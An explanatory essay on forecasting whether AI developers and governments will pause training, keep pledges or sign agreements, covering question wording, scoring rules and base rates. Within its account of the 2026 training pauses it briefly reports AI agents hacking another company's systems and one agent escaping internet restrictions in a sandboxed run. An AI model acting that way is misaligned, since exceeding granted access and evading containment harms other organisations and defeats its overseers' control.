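# Forecasting how AI developers and governments act under competition: methods for better-calibrated predictions

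## What is being forecast and how calibration is measured

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are often about what AI systems will be able to do, such as what score the best model will reach on a test by the end of next year. Conduct questions are about what a company or government will choose to do. The companies are developers, meaning those that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, most often OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Journalists usually call them labs. Forecasters answer with a probability rather than a word like "likely" because anyone can later compare a probability with what happened.

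Much of the method comes from political forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament in which competitors gave daily probabilities on hundreds of questions about topics such as elections, regime change and the eurozone crisis. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the tournament showed that tracking forecasters' accuracy can identify people and methods that do substantially better than a baseline.

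### The kinds of conduct question

Some conduct questions are about release timing, such as the invented question "Will Google DeepMind release its next flagship model to the public before 1 July 2027?" Others are about whether a developer will keep a pledge. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus is about whether anyone will release a frontier model in 2029 that no third party has evaluated for dangerous capabilities. This is close to a pledge question if developers have promised outside testing. In mid-2025, forecasters there put the probability of such a release at 51%.

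A Metaculus question on pausing, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), covered pauses before 2026, for safety reasons, of runs above a certain size. In mid-2025 its 85 forecasters together gave this a 2.5% probability. A question on joining an agreement, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), covered whether three developers would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. The forecast probability was 0.5% in late 2025.

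Forecasters can ask whether governments will regulate AI, restrict exports or negotiate agreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public estimated when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. A question about exports might ask whether the United States will tighten its limits on selling AI chips to China by a given date. For negotiation, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a small prediction market, gave a 6% chance in March 2026 that at least the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research to reduce the risk of extinction.

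### Why competition matters

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and its technical lead to competitors that don't. Its choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, and it may refuse to go first even if it would be willing to slow down alongside them. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made this point in a petition in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They urged Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development, and attributed companies' inability to slow down alone to "intense competitive pressure". Kim, in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, describes the same situation as an arms race.

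The "prisoner's dilemma" label is a bit loose. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so expectations would hardly matter. The employees' complaint is narrower. They say that slowing *alone* hurts a developer too much, so a developer might still slow if it trusted its rivals to follow. Formal models of the race depend on differences like this one.

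Competition does not always push AI developers to move faster. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after several of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic then took a similar step. A forecaster who assumed that companies in a race never pause would have been wrong about both. Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies, both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, appeared to be competing over which could look more attentive to safety.

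A pausing question makes a good running example:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind announce that it has halted all training of its most capable model for at least 14 consecutive days, for safety or security reasons?

Any probability attached to this question from here on is an illustration and not an estimate.

### Calibration and discrimination

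Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen, so it is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. To measure it, one checks whether about 20% of the events the person forecast at 20% happened, about 30% of those forecast at 30%, and so on. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* applied this check to a crowd forecasting disease outbreaks. The check requires many forecasts. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 10% to each of 20 unrelated events, two should happen on average, but there is about a 12% chance that none will ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), and an observer might then wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too high.

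Discrimination is the extent to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The meteorologist Glenn Brier distinguished it from calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), using an example of ten occasions, on three of which it rained. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide which day to take an umbrella.

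Forecasters can also tell better prospects from worse ones and still be poorly calibrated. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, researchers leading medical trials forecast whether their own trials would meet their main goal. When one successful and one failed trial were picked at random, the successful one had the higher forecast about 77% of the time. But the researchers gave success an average probability of 59.6%, and only 43.3% of the trials succeeded. Their forecasts for timing were much further off. They gave finishing on time an average probability of 72.2%, but only 13.4% of the trials did.

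### The Brier score

The usual way to grade a probability is to square its distance from the outcome. If $p$ is the probability given and $o$ is 1 when the event happened and 0 when it did not, the Brier score is

$$(p-o)^2$$

averaged over questions, and lower is better. Say a forecaster gives the example question 10%. If no developer announces such a halt in 2027, the score is $(0.1-0)^2 = 0.01$. If one does, it is $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so that his score runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at twice the figures here. Some authors still do this, and it is worth checking before comparing two numbers.)

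The trial leaders scored poorly on this measure despite their discrimination. Their forecasts of whether a trial would meet its main goal averaged 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Their forecasts of whether it would finish on time averaged 0.52, whereas forecasting the base rate (the share of trials that finish on time) for every trial would have scored 0.14.

One can split the average Brier score into parts. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set out the standard split, which goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

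$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination}$$

To compute it for yes-or-no questions, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let $\bar o$ be the share of all the events that happened, $w_k$ the fraction of forecasts in group $k$, $p_k$ the probability stated in that group and $\bar o_k$ the share of its events that happened. Then

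$$\text{Brier} = \bar o(1-\bar o) + \sum_k w_k (p_k-\bar o_k)^2 - \sum_k w_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Miscalibration is the gap between what the forecaster said and what happened, and discrimination is how far the groups differ from the overall average. Here are three invented forecasters who all answer the same 100 conduct questions, of which 20 resolve yes:

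| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every question | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% on the 20 that happened, 60% on the 80 that did not | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 70% on 20 questions (14 happened), 7.5% on 80 (6 happened) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0975 |

The forecaster in the middle row separates the events perfectly but still comes last, because 60% is far too high for events that never happen. This fault is easier to repair than the top row's. Anyone who noticed the pattern could read "90%" as yes and "60%" as no, whereas the top row gives no information about which events will happen. The same arithmetic explains Merkle and Hartman's point that if two forecasters get the same Brier score on the same questions, neither can beat the other on both calibration and discrimination. Their uncertainty terms are equal, so any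 advantage in calibration must be offset by an equal disadvantage in discrimination.

The uncertainty term also makes it a mistake to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions, a point made in training slides from NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency. If 2% of the events in one set happen and 50% of those in another, a forecaster who always gives the base rate will score about 0.02 on the first set and 0.25 on the second, without showing skill on either. Questions about pauses and treaties have mostly concerned rare events, so a good score on them may be very little evidence of skill.

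### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule ought to reward people for saying what they believe, and not every rule does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that simply pays out the probability you put on whatever happened. Asked whether a fair die will come up six, a forecaster who honestly says 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, and one who says 5% earns 0.80. Forecasters call a rule "proper" if honesty gives the best expected result. The Brier score is proper. For someone who believes the chance is $q$ and states $p$, the expected score is

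$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p=q$.

The logarithmic score is proper too. It is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever actually happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, and higher is better. The illustrative 10% scores about −0.11 if there is no halt and −2.30 if there is one. The difference from the Brier score shows up near certainty. On Metaculus' figures, someone who says 99% and is wrong gets −4.6, and someone who says 99.9% and is wrong gets −6.9. Under the Brier score those two mistakes are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. The squared error can never exceed 1. The logarithm has no floor, since each tenfold cut in the probability given to the true outcome costs another 2.3, and a forecast of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity. (Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1% or above 99.9%.)

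The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. Suppose the true chance of some pause is 2%, and one forecaster says 4% while another says 0.1%. Their errors add about the same amount to the expected Brier score, 0.0004 and 0.00036. Under the logarithmic score, the 0.1% forecast has an expected loss from error about six times that of the 4% forecast. This seems right, because a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-fifty chance warrant different preparations. Metaculus gives much the same reason for using logarithmic scores, namely that they are more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, where many of the consequential events lie.

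### What makes conduct questions hard

Forecasts of benchmark scores, meaning models' results on standard tests, have not been very accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt in which professional forecasters at the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting, suggests that the usually successful method of taking a base rate and adjusting it slightly may work less well for AI progress than reasoning from a big idea. Forecasters can still learn from new benchmark results as they come out. By the second year of Steinhardt's experiment, the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, although the superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still guessed too low.

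Forecasters get far less practice with pauses. A question by two Metaculus users, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), covered pauses through the end of 2024 and resolved No for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Late in 2025, the crowd forecast on the later Metaculus question had fallen to 0.1%, the lowest value the site accepts. That may have been sensible with only a few weeks left, but it would have been a poor guide to the following summer.

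Forecasters may also lack private information. When a forecaster considers the example question, a board may already have made the decision, and the people who know are often not allowed to say. Solflare's market on pauses, *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, which stood at 13% in June 2026, bars anyone holding material non-public information from trading. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reports that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they know from work. There are good reasons for such rules, but to the extent that they succeed, they keep the best evidence out of the market price.

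Developers and governments also respond to each other. The chance that Anthropic halts training in 2027 may be quite different if OpenAI has halted the month before, so a forecast about one developer contains several conditional forecasts based on what the others do. Conditional forecasts seem to be harder than ordinary ones, at least for AI systems. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

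Finally, a forecast can change the conduct it predicts. Sociologists use the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, and "suicidal prophecy" for a belief that leads people to prevent what it predicted. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of a country that believes its neighbour is aggressive, attacks first, and so causes the war it expected.

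A hypothetical case shows how this affects scoring. A developer called Alder has pledged to hold back each new model until outside testers have finished with it. If nobody expected Alder to break the pledge, the chance of its doing so would be 10%. But its rival Birch reads published forecasts and rushes its own release more when a breach looks likelier, which puts pressure on Alder. If every 10 points of published probability add 6 points to the real one, a website that publishes 70% raises the real chance to 52%. If Alder then breaks the pledge, the website gets an excellent Brier score of 0.09, while an analyst who privately and correctly judged that the chance would be 10% without a published forecast gets 0.81. Only a published forecast of 25% would still be accurate after publication, because $10 + 0.6 \times 25 = 25$. If the 70% forecast had instead alarmed a regulator who made Alder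 keep its pledge, the forecast would have looked wrong even though it was a useful warning.

Biggs would count the Alder case as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if someone involved failed to see that the belief had helped to cause the breach, but that condition doesn't affect scoring. His test is whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, and an outsider can rarely tell. The price on a small prediction market probably doesn't influence anyone's actions, but a forecast that a government commissions, or that an executive quotes to the board, might.

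The forecaster starts with the wording of the example question, since "all training" and "14 consecutive days" will decide the borderline cases. OpenAI's pause of August 2026, for example, covered only some training. The forecaster then looks for a base rate, works out how rivals would respond, weighs what developers say and do, and corrects for known biases. The next steps are to compare explanations of the same conduct, invite organised dissent, combine the estimates and, once 2027 is over, score the forecast.

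## Writing a question about a developer's conduct that can be settled

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training and gave safety as the reason. Whether this counts as "an AI company paused" depends on a forecasting question's resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event happened. At least five public questions about pauses have had different criteria, and on the same facts some resolve Yes and others No.

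### Five definitions of a pause

The Metaculus question on pausing could resolve Yes only if a developer announced before 2026 that it was halting all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, a market that copies the Metaculus outcome, reproduces the rules, which allowed a halt of any length. A developer could therefore have qualified by halting these runs for an afternoon, but not if it kept its largest run going.

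Metaculus forecasters gave this 5% in October 2024 and 4% in January 2025. In May 2025, the Manifold copy stood at 12% while the Metaculus forecast was falling toward 2.5%, even though the two questions had identical wording and had to resolve the same way. No developer is known to have made such an announcement by the deadline, so the correct outcome is No. Two related questions did resolve No: the one by jleibowich and will_aldred, which covered only pauses that followed the discovery of dangerous capabilities, and the Metaculus question on a joint statement by three developers.

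Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events, uses a much looser definition of a pause. The pause market on Solflare, at 13% on 8 June 2026, is a Kalshi contract. Under the terms in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, it pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or "any other AI research", for safety reasons. The pause has no minimum length, so stopping one small experiment for a weekend could count. The terms list the four companies' own releases and the New York Times as sources, but the summary Solflare shows traders lists only the New York Times. If a company announced a pause on its blog and the newspaper didn't report it, traders who had read the terms would expect a different payout from those who had read only the summary.

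Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes an item on a "capabilities pause" of at least a month. The pause must be an agreement between frontier companies not to advance capabilities, so a month without a model release isn't enough. The list's creator settles ambiguous cases using their best judgement.

A fourth definition is about cause. Manifold's *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments (as of Oct. 28 2023) cause them* covers whether the security commitments in Anthropic's safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, would delay its work on more powerful systems by at least a month. The market's author and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, decide the outcome together. If they disagree, the author will go down a list of five other people until one agrees to rule. The market's price was 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October.

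Traders soon found gaps in the wording. One read the policy as requiring nothing until after Anthropic had developed the models in question. Another asked whether commitments that Anthropic had not yet made could count. When asked about changed commitments, the author said that stricter replacements could still lead to a Yes, but a mixed set of changes would mean No. One trader objected that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token effort at safety and carry on. This trader cared about a different question from the literal one, namely whether Anthropic would pause long enough to solve the problems properly, and put the chance of that at about 5%.

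Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* counts a "meaningful limitation" as well as a pause, and gives delayed product releases as an example. It stood at 25% in May 2026, with only three traders. That price and Kalshi's 13% could both be right, because a delayed release counts on Manifold but not on Kalshi. The higher price therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Manifold's traders thought a pause was more likely.

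### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks.) OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

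The two weeks applied to only part of what OpenAI held back. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller-scale training continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A question that sets a minimum length for a pause could therefore get different answers depending on which of these runs the judge looked at.

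Anthropic disclosed its pause at the end of August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described a narrower pause of its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). A judge who relied on Nolan's wording might think Anthropic had stopped all training of its unreleased models.

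OpenAI's September halt was the widest of the three. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's decision to also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a trained model.) The halt was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

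The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's count of 11 days. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, so OpenAI seems to have started counting when the agent got out. In its earlier statement, OpenAI said it decided on the wider halt "subsequently", so the other training may have stopped for less than 11 days.

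OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A careful observer on 10 October could have believed the halt was in its third week, although training had resumed nine days earlier.

### The same events under each definition

The table applies each definition to the three pauses. It leaves out deadlines, because the Metaculus question expired before any of the pauses, and it changes the year in the example question from 2027 to 2026.

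| Definition | OpenAI, August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: all runs above a certain size, any length | Arguable | No | Probably yes |
| Kalshi: any training or research, any length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold: agreement between companies, at least a month | No | No | No |
| Manifold: at least a month's delay caused by Anthropic's 2023 commitments | Not covered | No | Not covered |
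| Manifold: pause or meaningful limitation by a major company | Probably yes | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Example question: all training of the most capable model, at least 14 days | No | No | No |

The entry is "arguable" because of the words "a certain size". In late August OpenAI was holding back its largest run while smaller ones continued, which looks a lot like a pause on everything above some threshold. But OpenAI never announced a threshold, and it chose what to pause by type of training and purpose, not size. I expect most judges, but not all, would say No.

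The answer for September under the Metaculus wording is only "probably" because OpenAI's phrase is ambiguous. "With tool-use" may apply only to inference, or to training and evaluation as well. When the halt ended, OpenAI mentioned resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference, so it is unclear whether pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had stopped.

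The uncertainty in the "major company" row is about which companies qualify. A company qualifies if its market capitalisation is above $100 billion or its annual revenue is above $50 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing trillion-dollar share listings but had not yet listed, and it is debatable whether a private company has a market capitalisation. If they do qualify, OpenAI had probably met the question's criteria before it announced the training pause, since Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was slowing work on Astra.

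Anthropic's pause of "several weeks" may or may not have lasted a month, but this hardly matters for the market on its 2023 commitments. In February the company had already dropped its pledge to pause, and it later paused because of incidents in July.

### A checklist, applied to the example question

Question writers could have avoided most of these disputes by settling nine things in advance. The nine are below, with rules for the example question, whose text stays the same.

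| Item | Rule for the example question |
|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or a company that takes over its model training |
| Act | Stopping training; delaying a release or stopping only tests does not count |
| Scope | Every kind of training, at any scale, of all models in the developer's most capable class, released or not |
| Duration | 14 days in a row from when the last of that training stopped; "two weeks" counts as 14 days |
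| Stated reason | The developer gives safety or security as the main reason |
| Source | The developer's publications and on-record statements, which override news reports |
| Deadline | The announcement comes in 2027; the developer may confirm the length until 31 January 2028 |
| Judge | A majority of three named people who have no job or financial stake at any of the developers |
| Edge cases | Abandoning one model while others in its class continue does not count; a halt ordered by a government counts if the developer announces it on safety grounds |

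The scope rule requires the halt to cover the whole class, which closes a loophole that the September halt exposed. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model that had reached the chatbot. If that was its most capable model, OpenAI had permanently halted "all training of its most capable model", and the example question would have resolved Yes even though work on similar models restarted within 11 days.

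A source rule could have decided the September case. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the agent's escape to 2 September, presumably a mistake for 20 September. A judge who took 2 September as the start of the halt would count 29 days instead of 11, enough to pass the 14-day test.

The question allows an extra month to confirm a halt's length because OpenAI took 22 days to disclose that it had resumed. If a developer announced a halt on 10 December 2027 and said nothing more until January, the judges would otherwise have to guess whether the halt had lasted 14 days. A halt that the developer first announces in January 2028 doesn't count, however long it lasted, because the question is about announcements in 2027.

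General statements of policy need care too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company was pacing development, "including pausing internal training". The statement gives no dates or scope, so it would not count as a new halt under these rules.

Under these rules, none of the 2026 pauses would have counted. OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's pause covered only some training, and OpenAI's September halt was too short. Small changes in wording could change that. If the question said "some training" instead of "all training", OpenAI's August pause would count and Anthropic's probably would. The September halt might count if the minimum were 7 days, depending on when the last training stopped and whether pre-training stopped at all.

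Strict rules can exclude events that people care about. If a developer halted everything except one trivial run for three months, the example question would still resolve No. Loosening the rules brings back the arguments about what is trivial. It is better to ask several questions that differ in one respect, such as one about halting all training and one about halting any training. For illustration, a forecaster might give 10% to the example question and 50% to the "any training" version. The first probability should never exceed the second, because a developer that halts all training has also halted some. Asking both questions therefore also exposes careless forecasts that break this rule.

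### When respondents forecast other people's answers

A question can have clear criteria and still produce a number that people misread. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked panellists to estimate what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average estimate for rapid progress was 23% of panellists, but the institute reported it as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

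Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. If an election forecaster expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%. Bouchard also imagined asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption slightly more likely than not should answer about 100%.

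The pseudonymous writer titotal worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Say an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to pick "rapid" with 90% probability if progress is rapid and, because panels make mistakes, with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel picks "rapid" is then

$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

which is well above her 23% for the event itself. The actual question was different again, since it was about the share of panellists. If the 90% and 20% are instead the shares who would say "rapid" in each case, her average expected share is also 36%, but her single most likely share is 20%. Which one she should give depends on the scoring. The institute scored answers by squared error, which makes the average the best answer, but few people would work this out in the middle of a survey. The descriptions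 alone took up three and a half pages, and at least one respondent, an experienced forecaster, later said he had misread the question.

The institute corrected its report within about two weeks of Bouchard raising the point. It now writes that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say that progress most closely matches the rapid scenario. The report now accurately describes what the institute asked, but the correction can't show what the respondents believed, because nobody knows how many of them were answering a different question.

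The institute asked about the panel's votes because anyone can count them, whereas a direct question would be hard to score if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed. Its researchers also told titotal that the error affected one of 18 questions and had no large effect on the report's main findings. Titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but suggested asking directly for the event's probability and adding a separate question about the panel's verdict.

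The same advice applies to conduct questions that need a judgement, such as whether a developer slowed down for safety reasons or because of a technical problem. The gap between the probability of an event and the probability of a Yes verdict can be especially large when the event is rare. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance of a full halt, and expects the judges to say Yes in 90% of real halts and, by mistake, in 5% of cases without one. The chance of a Yes is then $0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05 \approx 6.7\%$, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the judges' mistakes. The forecaster should answer 6.7% to get a good score, but the 2% estimate is the one a government needs if it wants to know how likely a halt is.

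## Starting from base rates: what companies and governments have done before

Once the wording is settled, a forecaster needs a starting probability. A base rate is the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, or how often it has happened over time. The similar cases are called a reference class, and most of the difficulty is in choosing them.

### The inside view and the outside view

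The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once asked a team writing a school textbook to estimate how long a finished draft would take. By his account in McKinsey Quarterly, the answers ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. According to Collins, in *The outside view*, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years, and nobody used the book. The expert's own written estimate had been close to everyone else's, even though he already knew about the other teams.

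In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called predicting from information about the case at hand the "internal approach" and predicting from how similar cases turned out the "external approach". Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) used the term "inside view" in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, and forecasters now usually call the two approaches the inside and outside views.

The inside view tends to make plans look too safe. A building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or bad weather. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. Pledges can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer will halt as promised only if its tests catch the danger, its managers believe the tests, its board accepts the losses and no rival's release changes anyone's mind. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that the developer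 halts is about 41%.

Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that detailed knowledge of a case makes it feel unique, which is a hazard for anyone who reads AI news every day. One of their remedies is to change the quantity being predicted. For example, percentage cost overruns may be easier to compare across unrelated projects than the costs themselves. To predict when Google DeepMind will release a model, a forecaster could ask how late developers usually are relative to their own announced dates.

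Their procedure has five steps: choose a reference class, work out how its outcomes are distributed, make an intuitive estimate, judge how predictable such cases are, and move the estimate toward the class average, moving it further when they are less predictable. If intuitive estimates have been useless in the past, the forecast should be the class average, however vivid the current impression is. They warned that nobody had systematically tested the procedure. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed a version of it, called "reference class forecasting", in 2005, and it was first used in project management on a tram line in Edinburgh.

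Questions about conduct rarely have one obviously right reference class, so it is best to use several. Listing the classes before counting any outcomes makes it harder to keep only the one that gives the expected answer. The forecaster then computes a rate for each class and tries to explain why the rates differ.

### A formula for rare events

One can list pledges and bills and count what share of them succeeded. Halts in training have no comparable list, so one can only count the months in which a halt happened and the months in which none did.

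The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success on the next trial as $(S+1)/(n+2)$ after $S$ successes in $n$ trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* that when time has no natural division into trials, the forecast depends on the trial length chosen. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, the rule gives a 67% chance of another decade without one when a trial is a decade, but 52% when a trial is a year.

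To avoid this, assume that events arrive at random at some unknown average rate $\lambda$ per month, so that the chance of none in $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda t}$. The forecaster also needs a prior, meaning a view of which rates are plausible before seeing the data. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives each rate a weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. After $k$ events in $T$ months, the chance of none in the next $t$ is

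$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,\lambda^{k-1/2}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1/2}e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda}=\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{k+1/2}$$

and the chance of at least one is therefore

$$1-\left(\frac{T}{T+t}\right)^{k+1/2}$$

In effect the forecaster starts with half an event already on the count, so an event that has never happened still gets some probability.

Sevilla and Erdil use other priors. A weight of $1/\lambda$ gives the exponent $k$, which makes a first event impossible because $k$ is zero until one happens. When the period was fixed in advance, they therefore add one imaginary event, which raises the exponent to $k+1$. When the period starts at the first recorded event, they leave that event out of the count because it provides no evidence about the rate, and this brings the exponent back to $k$. The exponent in the half-event version lies between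 these two.

### Counting halts for the example question

March 2023 is a reasonable month to start. OpenAI released GPT-4 then, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. From March 2023 to November 2026 is 45 months, and the example question covers 12 more. The answer depends on how many events the forecaster thinks those 45 months contained:

| What counts as an event | Events | Chance in 2027 |
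|---|---|---|
| Only halts that meet the example question's rules | 0 | 11% |
| All the pauses of 2026 together, as one episode | 1 | 30% |
| One for each company that paused | 2 | 45% |
| Each of the three pauses | 3 | 56% |

The prior matters too. With one event, the exponents $k$ and $k+1$ give 21% and 38% instead of 30%.

The bottom rows are hard to defend because the formula assumes that one event doesn't make another more likely. These three pauses had related causes and look more like one episode than independent decisions. Both companies first paused after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run.

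The choice between the top two rows is closer. The strict count is zero, which alone implies a forecast of 11%, but it leaves out the information in OpenAI's 11-day halt in September.

From here on, the running example uses 30% instead of 10%. Both figures are illustrative, and 30% is on the high side, since a developer that can stop for 11 days may not be willing to stop for 14, or to stop every kind of training.

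### Why the crowd said 2.5%

At the end of 2025 there had been 34 months without a halt, and the formula would have given a 14% chance of one in 2026. The Metaculus crowd had put a similar question at 2.5% in mid-2025. That question had only six months left to run, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. Here is the formula over the periods the crowd was actually forecasting:

| Date | Quiet months so far | Months left | Formula | Crowd |
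|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2024 | 20 | 14 | 23% | 5% |
| Start of January 2025 | 22 | 12 | 20% | 4% |
| End of June 2025 | 28 | 6 | 9% | 2.5% |

The crowd's forecast was lower by a factor of roughly four or five throughout. In mid-2025 Metaculus showed a range of 1% to 5% around the 2.5%, so even the top of the range was well below 9%. The gap is more puzzling given the difference in wording, because the Metaculus question accepted a halt of any length, which should have made its probability higher.

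This may be partly because the formula's estimate is too high. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that Laplace's rule usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, because it starts by giving the event a 50% chance. Adding half an imaginary event instead of a whole one lowers the estimate, but it would still be too high if halts are very rare.

The crowd may also have been counting more years without a halt. The formula gives 2.5% in June 2025 after about 115 months without one, which is almost exactly the time since OpenAI's founding in December 2015. Someone who thought all those years were relevant would have agreed with the crowd, while someone who thought nobody had much reason to pause before GPT-4 would have said 9%.

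Traders could also use evidence that the formula ignores. No developer was visibly preparing to stop in 2025, but by June 2026 Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* had reported that Anthropic was calling for the world to have an option to slow or pause frontier development. This time traders' estimate was higher than the formula's. The market on Solflare, which used a much looser definition of a pause, stood at 13% that month, while the formula gave only 8%, based on 39 months without a pause and seven remaining.

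No halt occurred before 2026, so the crowd's 2.5% forecast gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 9%. This is weak evidence that 2.5% was the better estimate, because a forecaster who said 9% also thought a halt was unlikely.

### How much old years should count

The simplest way to deal with changed conditions is to drop the older months. But the formula then has less data, so the prior dominates the result. If we count only the last 12 months, which had no qualifying halt, the formula gives a 29% chance of one in the next 12. If we count only the last three, it gives 55%, which is an absurd forecast to draw from three months without a halt. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using their rule when the observed period is much shorter than the forecast period.

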